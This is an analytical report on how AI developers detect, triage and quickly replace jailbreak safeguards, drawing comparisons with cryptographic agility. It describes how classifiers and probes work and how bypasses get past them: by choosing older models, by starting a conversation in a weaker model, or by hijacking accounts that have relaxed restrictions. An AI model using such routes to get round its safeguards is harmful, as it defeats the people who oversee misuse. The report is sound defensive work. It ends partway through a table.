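A hosted model may have hundreds of millions of users, but the one company that operates it can immediately send every request through a new classifier, without users updating anything. In cryptography, both ends of a connection have to support a new algorithm before they can use it. The model's operator also knows which requests still go through the old safeguard, whereas Barker and colleagues recommend special mechanisms for checking whether other people's cryptographic systems have changed.

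Cryptographers also have to deal with files and signatures that people made with the old algorithm. A classifier evaluates only new requests, so replacing it involves no such backlog. An AI developer could therefore distribute a new classifier in hours, whereas distributing the replacement for SHA-1 took decades.

This advantage disappears when a developer releases a model's weights, which are then as hard to change as a chip that has left the factory. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a similar concern about hardware, warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

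AI developers also get far more practice at replacing broken defenses than cryptographers do. Barker and colleagues note that cryptographic algorithms rarely fail without warning, and even HAWK had survived several earlier attacks that Ducas says came very close to succeeding. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute found universal bypasses of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing. A team that repairs safeguards every few weeks can become good at it, but each replacement may also fail soon after deployment, so the team has to keep building and testing new ones.

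### Where AI developers have the harder task

Cryptographers try to have a spare algorithm ready before they need one. In March 2025, NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM, its main standard for encryption that can resist quantum computers. HQC needs more computing resources, but it relies on different mathematics, so a flaw in ML-KEM would not necessarily affect it. Even this spare takes years to prepare. At the time, NIST expected to publish a draft standard in about a year and the final one in 2027.

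Anthropic, by contrast, trained Fable 5's replacement classifier after the suspension began. OpenAI's second, stricter refusal boundary for GPT-6 Astra is closer to a spare, since the company trained it before release. But both boundaries are stored in the same weights, and a bypass that defeats the ordinary one may defeat the stricter one too.

#### Shared flaws

A spare is useful only if it does not fail in the same way as the original. Cryptographers can name the mathematical problem behind each algorithm and choose a spare that relies on a different one. In NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, HAWK was the only candidate based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The other eight belong to four different mathematical families, and the attack on HAWK did not affect them.

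Nobody can describe so precisely what a classifier relies on. Two classifiers built from the same base model, or trained on the same examples, may miss the same requests. If each misses 1% of harmful requests, only 0.01% get past both when the misses are unrelated, but 1% do when the misses are identical. Even a safeguard from another company may not be different enough, since Barton-Cooper's universal bypass worked on models from several developers.

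#### Statistical failure

An attack on HAWK-512 would still take about 2¹⁰⁸ operations, more than any attacker could carry out. A classifier gives much weaker protection. Anthropic's replacement classifier for Fable 5 misses fewer than 1% of attempts that use the reported technique, but a persistent user could still get through unless Anthropic banned the account first.

A cryptographic attack is also often easier to confirm than a safeguard bypass. Anthropic's code attacked a small practice version of HAWK, recovered a working key and used it to sign a message, which NIST's reference software then accepted as validly signed. There is no equivalent check for whether an answer is harmful enough to count as a bypass, and Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the Amazon report for weeks. Some cryptographic attacks are hard to confirm too. The same Claude model found a faster attack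 on a weakened form of AES, but running it in full would have taken far too much computation, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

#### Effects on harmless users

A new encryption algorithm should work for the same messages as the old one. It may be slower or use more space, but engineers can usually calculate the difference beforehand. For example, a signature made with ML-DSA, one of NIST's quantum-resistant standards, is 2,420 bytes long, about six times the length of an RSA signature of similar strength against ordinary computers.

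A new classifier changes which requests users can make, as Fable 5's did for routine coding, and a developer can only estimate these effects by testing the classifier on a sample of traffic. NIST can test whether a program implements an approved algorithm correctly because each input has a right output, but many requests to an AI model have no agreed answer. For example, whether a model should help a stranger test a known software flaw is a policy decision, which the developer may later change. For AI safeguards, "preserving ongoing operations" therefore has to include limiting false positives as well as keeping the service online.

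### Old models and downgrade attacks

In a downgrade attack, an attacker interferes with the negotiation between two computers so that they choose a weak algorithm both still support. Even a sound new algorithm doesn't protect users who can be steered away from it. Protocol designers defend against this by making the negotiation tamper-proof and removing the weak algorithm.

An old AI model with outdated safeguards has a similar vulnerability. Barton-Cooper's bypass, for example, failed on recent Claude models but still worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a developer offers both old and new models, a user can select the old one. Tamper-proof negotiation would not help, because the attacker is the person choosing the model. The developer has to update the old model's safeguards, restrict access to it or retire it.

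Replacing weak safeguards on an older AI model is often less urgent than replacing a weak cipher. A weak cipher exposes the same secrets that a strong one would have protected, but an older model often has less knowledge and fewer capabilities to misuse. A model that cannot plan a cyberattack is not much of a danger even with poor safeguards. Developers therefore need to check what each old model can do before deciding how urgently to protect it.

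Two less obvious routes also need protection. The weaker Claude model that takes over requests blocked by Fable 5's classifier needs sound safeguards of its own. So do access programmes such as OpenAI's, which relaxes GPT-6 Astra's restrictions for approved cyber-defenders. An attacker who took over an approved account could get the weaker restrictions without any bypass, which is probably the closest AI equivalent of tampering with a cryptographic negotiation.

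### Information that has already got out

Replacing an algorithm does not protect messages that an attacker has already copied. DiMolfetta reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now. They could decrypt these later if they found a way to break the algorithm, which is one reason to change algorithms before anyone can break them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that on 2 December 2026 the agency urged operators of national security systems to move to new algorithms faster and build crypto agility.

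Harmful information from an AI model is also impossible to recall. Someone who bypasses an AI safeguard can read the answer immediately, whereas someone who records an encrypted message has to wait until the algorithm fails, and by then the secret may be worthless. Fast containment therefore matters more for AI, since every day of exposure can give attackers more usable information.

An AI developer that keeps conversations can search them after a disclosure, whereas a bank usually cannot tell who has recorded its encrypted traffic. The search can show whether a user got one harmless answer or most of the steps towards a weapon, but it does not undo the disclosure.

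### Requirements for safeguard agility

Crypto agility is thus a good guide to organising the work, but a poor guide to how long a replacement will last or how to test it. Taken together, the similarities and differences suggest six requirements for an AI developer:

1. Keep a current inventory of which safeguards protect each model and product, including older models, fallback models and special access programmes.
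2. Make safeguards separate enough from the main model that staff can change them without retraining it.
3. Prepare and test a spare before a bypass appears, and check that known bypasses of the main safeguard do not also defeat the spare.
4. Before each replacement, test the reported bypass, reworded versions of it, earlier bypasses and a large sample of harmless requests. Set limits for both missed attacks and false positives in advance.
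5. Control who can weaken or switch off a safeguard, and retire or restrict any model that the developer can no longer protect.
6. Keep enough records to find earlier uses of a bypass, and rehearse the whole response so that staff know how long it takes.

A spare will probably be the hardest of these to justify, because the developer has to pay to build, test and update a safeguard that may go unused. NIST accepted a similar cost with HQC, which it intends as a replacement for ML-KEM only if ML-KEM proves vulnerable. The benefit to an AI developer would depend on how often its main safeguard fails, and the UK institute's results suggest that it would fail much more often than an encryption standard.

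## Designing a system whose safeguards can be changed quickly

A developer can replace safeguards quickly if most of the protection sits in parts that staff can change without retraining the main model. The speed of each change depends on how much training it requires and how much testing is needed to rule out harm to ordinary users. Editing a list of accounts requires little testing because it affects only those accounts, while further training of the main model requires a lot because it could alter any of the model's answers. The table ranks the safeguards from fastest to slowest to change, based mainly on the work involved, because few developers publish how long these changes take.

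| Safeguard | Steps of a change | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account blocks | Flag the account, review it, restrict it | Harmless users who share the account lose access | The attacker opens another account |
| Matching rules | Find wording that recurs in the bypass, write a pattern, test it on stored prompts | Upkeep as rules accumulate | The attacker rewords the prompt |
| Classifier thresholds | Choose a new cut-off, estimate the extra blocks from past traffic, switch | More false positives | The classifier scores the bypass as harmless, so no tolerable cut-off catches it |
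| Written policies read at run time | Rewrite the policy, test it on labelled examples, switch | Every check takes more time and computing | The classifier misapplies the new wording |
| Trained probes and classifiers | Revise the rules or examples, retrain, test, release in stages | Staff time, and a wait while the bypass needs some other containment | The new version blocks requests that the old one rightly allowed |
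| Refusal training | Train the main model further, test all its behaviour, release a new version | The most training and testing | Unrelated behaviour changes |

### Accounts, rules and thresholds

Account blocks are fast but often imprecise. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, OpenAI can suspend a business's access for seven days if the business's traffic shows too many signs of suspicious cyber activity. That business may have thousands of users. If it labels each user's requests with a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend one person, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. In either case, anyone else who knows the bypass can keep using it.

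Matching rules act on the attack technique itself. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the technology company Cisco writes them for the AI safeguards it sells. Analysts look for wording that recurs in a new attack and write a pattern to match it, in a format that security companies first used to recognise malware. They then run the pattern over a large store of prompts to see which harmless ones it would block. A rule always treats the same text the same way, so this test predicts its effects well, but the rule can miss a reworded version of the attack.

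Software can write such rules quickly. In the prototype that *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, one model judges every answer before the user sees it. When this judge finds a harmful answer, another component writes a new rule, typically in about two seconds. The rules add only 11 to 15 milliseconds to a request, whereas the judge adds about a second. However, 520 test prompts produced roughly 240 rules, and the time to check pattern-matching rules grows in proportion to their number. The two seconds also don't include testing whether a rule blocks harmless requests. The prototype can write rules only against bypasses that its judge can already detect.

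Staff can change a threshold by editing one number. In Anthropic's two-stage design, lowering the first threshold sends more traffic to the stronger check and mainly increases computing use, while lowering the second blocks more harmless requests. Staff can therefore lower the first threshold with little harm to users, although this helps only if the stronger check detects the bypass.

One small case suggests how quickly developers can make such adjustments. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after Claude Fable 5 launched, asking it "What is protein?" made the system switch to a weaker model. Within about two days, the same question got a normal answer. Retraining a classifier in that time would be quick, so Anthropic may instead have changed a threshold or added an exception.

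### Training classifiers from written rules

Traditional classifiers learn from thousands of examples that staff have collected and labelled. If the developer changes its policy, staff have to revise the examples and train again. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers reduce this work because a model generates the examples from written rules. Anthropic introduced the method in 2025, and it works as follows:

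1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that the classifier should allow or block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.
2. Claude uses the list to generate many requests and answers of each kind.
3. Software varies these examples by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known bypasses.
4. Staff train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. They add a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor to reduce false positives.
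5. In use, the input classifier checks each request. The output classifier checks the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and can stop it partway through.

Checking each token lets people read an answer as the model writes it. But the classifier can stop the answer only once it detects harm, and by then the user already has the earlier text.

To cover a new bypass, staff can add its style to the third step and retrain. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could adapt the constitution "rapidly" to new attacks, but it didn't say how long this would take. Its later revision of Fable 5's biology safeguards followed the same steps and took several weeks. Anthropic also consulted experts inside and outside the company, and checked that the new classifier still caught both harmful requests and professional research that could be used for good or harm. Staff could skip much of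 the consultation when responding to a bypass because the rules on what to block would stay the same.

The results published in 2025 come from different versions of the system. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. None of them found a universal bypass, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic then built a revised version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing power use by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of testing are therefore evidence about the prototype. Anthropic tested the revised version mainly with machine-written prompts before the public trial, in which a participant found a universal bypass.

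### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that the separate input and output classifiers shared a weakness. Each checked only part of the exchange, so a request and an answer could each look harmless alone but be harmful together. In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor that its researchers had built in three stages.

The researchers first replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together as the model writes. This used 50% more compute than the older pair, so they put a smaller classifier in front that passed only about 10% of traffic on to the exchange classifier. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

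The probe is a short calculation. At each token, it takes the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity, *a*, and computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, used as the estimated probability of harm. A single odd token could raise this estimate, so during training the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens before converting it. They also gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, because otherwise the probe would have learned to give high scores to the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

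The probe adds very little computation because the main model has already computed the activations *a* that it reads. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. When the probe's score is high enough, a stronger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

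The next table compares the designs. A "serious bypass" here is one that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an undefended model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
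| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computing power. The final design uses over 40 times less than the exchange classifier alone, and Anthropic puts its total overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate improved more modestly, to 0.05% from 0.073% for the older design when retrained and recalibrated for this comparison. Anthropic's own comparison suggests a larger improvement because it uses the 0.38% published in 2025 as the baseline.

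The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Testers found one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the older design's rate, so the difference could partly be luck. They found eight in 993,000 attempts across the three newer designs, which makes a real improvement more likely, although the questions and rewards changed between rounds. About 1,700 hours of testing produced no universal bypass of the final design, but experts using automated tools outside the reward programme found universal bypasses of the version with the small classifier in front.

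Some bypasses also make the model less capable. One technique that Anthropic studied cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. Designers should not rely on this loss of capability for protection. A later paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), found that sophisticated bypasses now reduce frontier models' capabilities very little, according to PulseAugur's summary. OpenAI found much the same with GPT-5.6.

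The probe has advantages for a team that expects to replace safeguards often. It reached its best performance with about a quarter of the training examples, so a team could retrain it with less data. Its errors also overlapped less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' errors did with each other, so a probe would make a better spare than a second text classifier. But further training of the main model may make the old probe less accurate, whereas a text classifier is easier to move between models.

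### Classifiers that read a policy at run time

A developer can avoid retraining a classifier by giving it the rules along with each request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight classifiers that work this way. The operator supplies a written policy and the content to check, and the classifier reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. Staff can change what it blocks by editing the policy. They can also read the reasoning to see why it made a mistake, although the reasoning sometimes includes rules that are not in the policy.

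OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and says it can update policies in live service faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it releases a new model, OpenAI often starts with a strict policy and relaxes it as it learns about the risks. Other companies can adopt new rules just as easily. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced rules for protecting teenagers, written as prompts that any operator of gpt-oss-safeguard can use.

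The drawback is that the classifier has to reason about every item it checks. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computing power. Anthropic's 2026 design has an overhead of about 1%, but the figures are not directly comparable because that design covers only weapons-related requests. OpenAI limits the computation by using small, fast classifiers to choose which content needs reasoning. If a bypass also gets past these small classifiers, however, the new policy is never applied. OpenAI also runs some checks while the model is answering, so that users don't have to wait.

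OpenAI says these classifiers can also be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a classifier had to apply several policies to the same content and passed only if it got every one right. The larger open model passed 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. If the test used five policies, for example, a classifier that got each one right 86% of the time would pass only about 47% of the time, assuming independent errors. Still, staff who add a new rule to a long policy should check that the classifier continues to apply the old ones.

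Newer designs have made the reasoning much faster. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) compressed it into ten internal steps that the classifier never writes out. The classifier ran about 11 times faster than a comparable reasoning model and averaged 84.5% accuracy. *RealGuard* (2026) used a similar method to cut the time per check from 792 to 57 milliseconds, and it detected harmful requests slightly better. *Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges policies as a tree whose branches staff can edit. A conventionally trained model that writes out its verdict was about as accurate but took nearly nine times as long. In one test on software flaws, however, Jev-Guard's accuracy fell from 97% on single functions to 50% on pairs, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. All these results come from fixed sets of examples, whereas Anthropic's testers kept adapting their attacks.

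A classifier may also keep applying the idea of harm it learned in training, even when the new policy differs. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image classifiers for this by keeping the image the same and changing the policy so that the correct decision reverses. A developer could do the same with text before relying on an edited policy in an emergency. When a new bypass is found, an edited policy would probably work best to contain it while staff train a classifier that needs less compute.

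### Why refusal training comes last

OpenAI now trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies, so the policies become part of the weights. If a policy becomes stricter, a faster safeguard such as a classifier can start blocking requests that the model would still answer. If the policy becomes looser, the faster safeguards cannot remove the model's learned refusals, so it may keep refusing until the developer retrains it or switches to a different version.

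A developer may be able to contain most bypasses without changing refusal training. Anthropic used different main models when comparing its designs, but argued that this hardly mattered because the classifiers mostly determine how robust the whole system is. Waiting for a more capable model is a poor substitute for work on safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies said that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the differences in models' resistance to bypasses.

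### Releasing a new version safely

A faulty update can do more damage than the bypass it fixes. Security vendors have broken their customers' systems by releasing updates that treated harmless activity as an attack. A retrained classifier carries the same risk because it may unexpectedly block requests that its predecessor allowed.

Swanda and colleagues report that Cisco never alters a safeguard that is already in service. The team installs each new version beside the old one, which keeps working unchanged, and the system routes each customer's requests to one of the two. The team first runs the new version on stored prompts and examines every decision that differs from the old version's. The new version then scores live traffic without blocking anything. If false positives, missed attacks and the overall share of blocked requests stay within limits, the team moves customers to the new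 version gradually. It can return them to the old version immediately if something goes wrong.

For a trained model, the process takes "several days to weeks". Matching rules go through fewer stages, and the trial on live traffic is optional. Testing a rule also takes little compute because the team reuses the trained models' stored scores. Cisco therefore releases a rule as interim protection while it retrains the model. Swanda and colleagues give no response times for actual attacks, so it is unclear how much time the rules save in practice.

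Anthropic also tested its 2026 design on live traffic, without blocking any requests, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A month would be too long during an active bypass, but a large service may not need that long. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, 100,000 requests would give staff about 50 flagged requests to review, and a model with hundreds of millions of users would receive 100,000 requests very quickly. A short trial could still miss problems that appear only at certain times or in less common languages.

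Cisco's procedure needs two changes to work for safeguards against misuse. First, Cisco's customers want protection from attacks, but a person using a bypass wants to avoid the new safeguard and could open several accounts during a gradual release to find one that still has the old version. A developer could reduce this risk by updating new and suspicious accounts first. Second, staff should keep the interim rule or stricter threshold until the replacement has proved reliable, because returning to the old version reopens the bypass.

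### A weaker model for blocked requests

False positives do less harm if a blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model, as on Fable 5. The developer can then contain a bypass by setting a stricter threshold while giving most users some help.

The right fallback depends on the type of danger. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but passes blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Opus 5.5 in biology. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no fallback. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex similarly sent suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2 and, after repeated flags, sent all of an account's requests there. Users reported dozens of cases in which ordinary programming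 triggered this rerouting.

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell users when this happens. An alternative is to weaken the answer without telling the user, which Anthropic did at Fable 5's launch for some requests about developing advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that critics thought a tool should either do what they asked or openly refuse. Secrecy may make it harder for an attacker to tell whether a bypass has worked. But harmless users can't report a false positive they never notice, so the developer loses information it needs to improve the classifier. On the later Opus 5.5, similar requests are visibly switched to another model.

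A visible block gives attackers information they can use to keep rewording a request until it gets through. Anthropic makes this more expensive by charging for some requests that it blocks before the model answers. It charges only in the categories with the fewest false positives, which include biology but not cybersecurity.

*The weakest model in the selector* argues that a chat service is only as secure as the weakest model it offers, because users can start a conversation with that model and continue it with a stronger one. The classifiers therefore need to check the whole conversation again after every switch between models. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, and a user who returns to Opus 5.5 after a block may be blocked again because the original request is still in the conversation.

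Businesses that use Claude through its programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request returns no answer. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic supported automatic switching only on its own interface and on the Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. A stricter threshold would have interrupted the work of customers on other platforms much more.

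### Cloud partners, stored data and older models

Customers can also use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a repair is complete only when it covers these services too. InfoQ (2026) reports that when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, it asked AWS to revoke all users' access. When the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic restored access on its own services first and promised to restore it on the three partners' services "as quickly as possible". A developer should agree with its partners in advance on who can install a new classifier or withdraw a model.

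Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, do not let the developer store their conversations. Classifiers can still block their requests in real time, but an offline monitor has nothing to review. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that this matters because sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts. Staff also have fewer examples for training a replacement.

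Since Fable 5, Anthropic has by default kept conversations with its most capable models for at least 30 days. AWS enforces this requirement by refusing requests to these models from accounts that allow no storage. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only what a classifier has flagged. Classifiers often fail to flag a new bypass, so keeping only flagged traffic may discard the conversations that staff need.

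Anthropic is introducing a compromise in stages from autumn 2026. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems search it for misuse and report what they find to the customer. This protects privacy because no Anthropic employee has to read the data, but it may slow the response to a new bypass if Anthropic has to wait for the customer's staff to investigate. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Covered Models* says some customers can use Fable models with no data storage, although the real-time classifiers still apply. For such customers, OpenAI blocks individual suspicious requests in addition to restricting accounts.

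Older models are harder to monitor because Anthropic's storage rule does not cover models released before Fable 5, which remain under customers' existing agreements. A new text classifier could protect several of these models after being tested on each, but each model would need its own probe. Retiring an old model may be cheaper than maintaining its safeguards.

### Released weights

None of these designs can help much once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the classifiers or train it to stop refusing. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts about 7,000 models whose safeguards people have deliberately removed, and says current defences fail after a few dozen steps of such training. Researchers have tried to make refusals survive it, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns against relying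 too heavily on current methods.

A company that hosts an open model can still put a replaceable classifier in front of it, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard makes this easier. The classifier protects only the company's service, so an attacker can avoid it by downloading the model and running it elsewhere. If the classifier's weights are also public, an attacker can test attacks on a private copy without triggering an account block or leaving records for an offline monitor to review.

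The developer can therefore fix such a model only before releasing the weights. It could first offer the model only as a hosted service and see which bypasses people find, while it can still change the safeguards or decide not to release the weights. Even a long trial would not reveal every bypass, and after the release the developer can improve only the next model.

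## Learning of a bypass and deciding how urgent it is

A developer that can retrain a classifier within a day may still leave a bypass open for a month if nobody reports it. That month counts towards the exposure window but not towards response time. Once a report arrives, staff have to decide whether to act immediately, wait for the next routine update or close the report. The industry has only a draft scale for that decision.

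### How reports reach the developer

The developer's offline monitor is the only way to learn of a bypass that doesn't rely on someone choosing to report it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that such a monitor can outperform a real-time classifier because no user is waiting for it to finish. Detection is delayed until the system reaches a conversation and an analyst notices that several odd exchanges share a technique. The monitor can't cover customers who store no conversations, and it can miss exchanges that look harmless. Anthropic planned to measure such misses by running its monitors on the accounts of people it pays to attack its safeguards. If 20 of them had working bypasses and the monitor flagged 15, it would be missing a quarter of such users. The miss rate for criminals could be higher, since they have more reason to hide.

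Bug bounties pay outsiders to report bypasses. An earlier Anthropic programme offered up to $15,000 for a new universal bypass in a high-risk field, and by May 2025 the company paid $1,500 to $26,000 for universal bypasses concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its public trial that February, the four people who got answers to all eight questions needed about 50 hours each on average, and at least 33. At 50 hours, the top payment comes to $520 an hour. Because Anthropic pays more for broader and higher-quality bypasses, a participant with a narrow one has a reason to improve it before reporting it, which delays the report. A bounty also misses people whom the developer has not accepted or who refuse its non-disclosure agreement. Some bounties are open for only a month or two.

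Government institutes and contracted testers can report quickly because they already work with the developer's staff. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites an example from the Claude Fable 5 model card, in which the UK AI Security Institute developed a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic evidently did not count this bypass as universal. But much of this testing takes place before launch and lasts only as long as the developer allows, so it misses techniques that people invent later. A report can also reach a government before the developer has the details, as Anthropic says happened with the Amazon findings in June 2026. Anthropic has since promised to notify the US government of significant bypasses, but that does not speed up reports from the government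 to the developer.

Anthropic also hires threat intelligence firms, which watch public forums and black markets for universal bypasses. They also look for leaked API keys (the credentials programs use to reach a model), especially those of organisations exempt from the classifiers. These firms can find only what somebody advertises or leaks. Anthropic argued in 2025 that a criminal was unlikely to have an effective universal bypass that nobody else knew about. The criminal would have to find it well before bounty hunters and other researchers did, and anyone selling it would have to avoid buyers who might claim the bounty. This is plausible if there are few techniques to find, but criminals and bounty hunters may well find different ones if there are many, as FAR.AI's count of more than 100 million possible combinations suggests.

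Public posts about a bypass can reach the developer within minutes, but they reach criminals just as fast. Staff also have to check each post, because some are wrong. The most dangerous bypasses are probably the least likely to be posted, because responsible researchers keep them private. Researchers can also sell a bypass to a third party such as 0DIN, which pays according to severity and impact. The developer then learns of it only when the buyer passes it on.

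### Why outside researchers report late or never

A researcher who finds a dangerous bypass and wants to tell only the developer often has no good way to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the reporting channels in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting misuse bypasses. At other companies, and often at those two as well, they had needed personal contacts to get a finding to the right team. Even FAR.AI, which Gleave runs and which tests models before launch for many developers, has had an uneven experience. Developers listen, but they dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

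The table shows the main channels at the time of the survey.

| Developer | Channel for misuse bypasses | Conditions | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bounty for weapons-related bypasses | Acceptance into the programme and a non-disclosure agreement | No promised time reported |
| Anthropic | Open programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 | No agreement to sign and no payment; researchers coordinate the timing of publication | Round-the-clock monitoring of key channels announced, but no reply time |
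| OpenAI | Bounty for weapons-related bypasses | Acceptance into the programme and a non-disclosure agreement | No promised time reported |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside its products | None reported | No acknowledgement of feedback; no guarantee of action on complaints |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | None reported | Only an automated reply in Barton-Cooper's case |
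| Meta | None reported; its disclosure programme excludes bypasses | Not applicable | Not applicable |

General feedback channels are poorly suited to reporting a bypass. Google's tools, for example, let a user mark an answer as unsafe, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no way to describe the method that produced it. A developer that received only the answer would have to rediscover the method before blocking it.

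Legal protection is also unclear. Testing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. Companies often promise not to sue security researchers who follow certain rules (a "safe harbour"), but the promise may not cover bypasses if the programme excludes them. The entry for Anthropic's former vulnerability programme on HackerOne, a platform that runs such schemes, lists the platform's standard safe harbour as active but leaves the field for its AI safe harbour empty. Anthropic has since moved these reports to its bug bounty. The field may be empty only because nobody filled it in, but a researcher with evidence of a weapons recipe would reasonably want to know whether they are protected.

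Non-disclosure agreements cause a further delay when a bypass works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the bounty agreements do not clearly allow a researcher who has reported a bypass to one developer to warn the others. News of the bypasses that affect the most models may therefore take the longest to reach every developer that needs to fix them.

Anthropic's cyber programme avoids this problem by explicitly allowing researchers to report the same bypass to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, since the company opened the cyber channel after the government forced Fable 5 offline. Another possible reason is that companies can patch a software flaw once they know about it, but instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous after the developer has blocked the bypass. This could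 justify keeping the answers and perhaps the prompts secret, but it does not justify forbidding a researcher from saying, after the repair, that a bypass existed.

### Developers' concerns and the proposed remedies

Developers have reasons to be careful about opening a reporting channel to everyone. A screenshot may come from a different model, or the answer may contain only textbook facts, so staff have to reproduce the result before they can judge it. Anthropic's public bounty for software flaws deals with this by requiring a working demonstration, but for a weapons-related bypass, that demonstration is itself a dangerous document. The bounty also warns that staff will probably close some reports as duplicates if a broader repair already in progress would fix the flaws they describe. This is efficient, but a researcher could easily mistake it for a dismissal.

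Publicity also matters. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that a bypass can get a product taken off the market even when its developer considers the bypass minor, so announcing one too early can do harm. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that concern about publicity gives developers a reason to understate severity, particularly when they advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Excessive secrecy can also backfire, because researchers who cannot report a bypass on acceptable terms may publish it. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious researcher may sell a bypass.

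Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that harmful outputs and full prompts should stay confidential. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period, and tell governments and other affected developers about it at any time. They also want reporting channels to stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm. Developers would publish their criteria for judging severity, and researchers could appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include these cases in its published statistics.

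One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would check researchers' identities, grade their reports and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated repairs of software flaws between researchers and vendors since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, though it works only if developers choose to respond.

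A clearinghouse might add a step without saving time when a bypass affects only one company. It would help much more when a bypass works on several developers' models, because the researcher could report it once instead of looking for a channel to each company. The main risk is that a clearinghouse would hold many working universal bypasses in one place, making it an attractive target for theft. It could reduce this risk by deleting the full prompts once every affected developer had confirmed its repair.

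### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers cannot treat every reported bypass as an emergency, so they need to sort reports by urgency. In 2025, Anthropic listed four considerations for deciding how and when to respond to a bypass: whether the technique is public, how broad and effective it is, what resources a repair needs, and how much the repair would affect legitimate users. A bypass could therefore wait longer either because it was less dangerous or because repairing it would take more resources or affect legitimate users more, and an outsider could not tell which reason explained the delay.

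Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) in July 2026 and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale mostly separates how dangerous a bypass is from how hard it is to fix. Staff score each bypass on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
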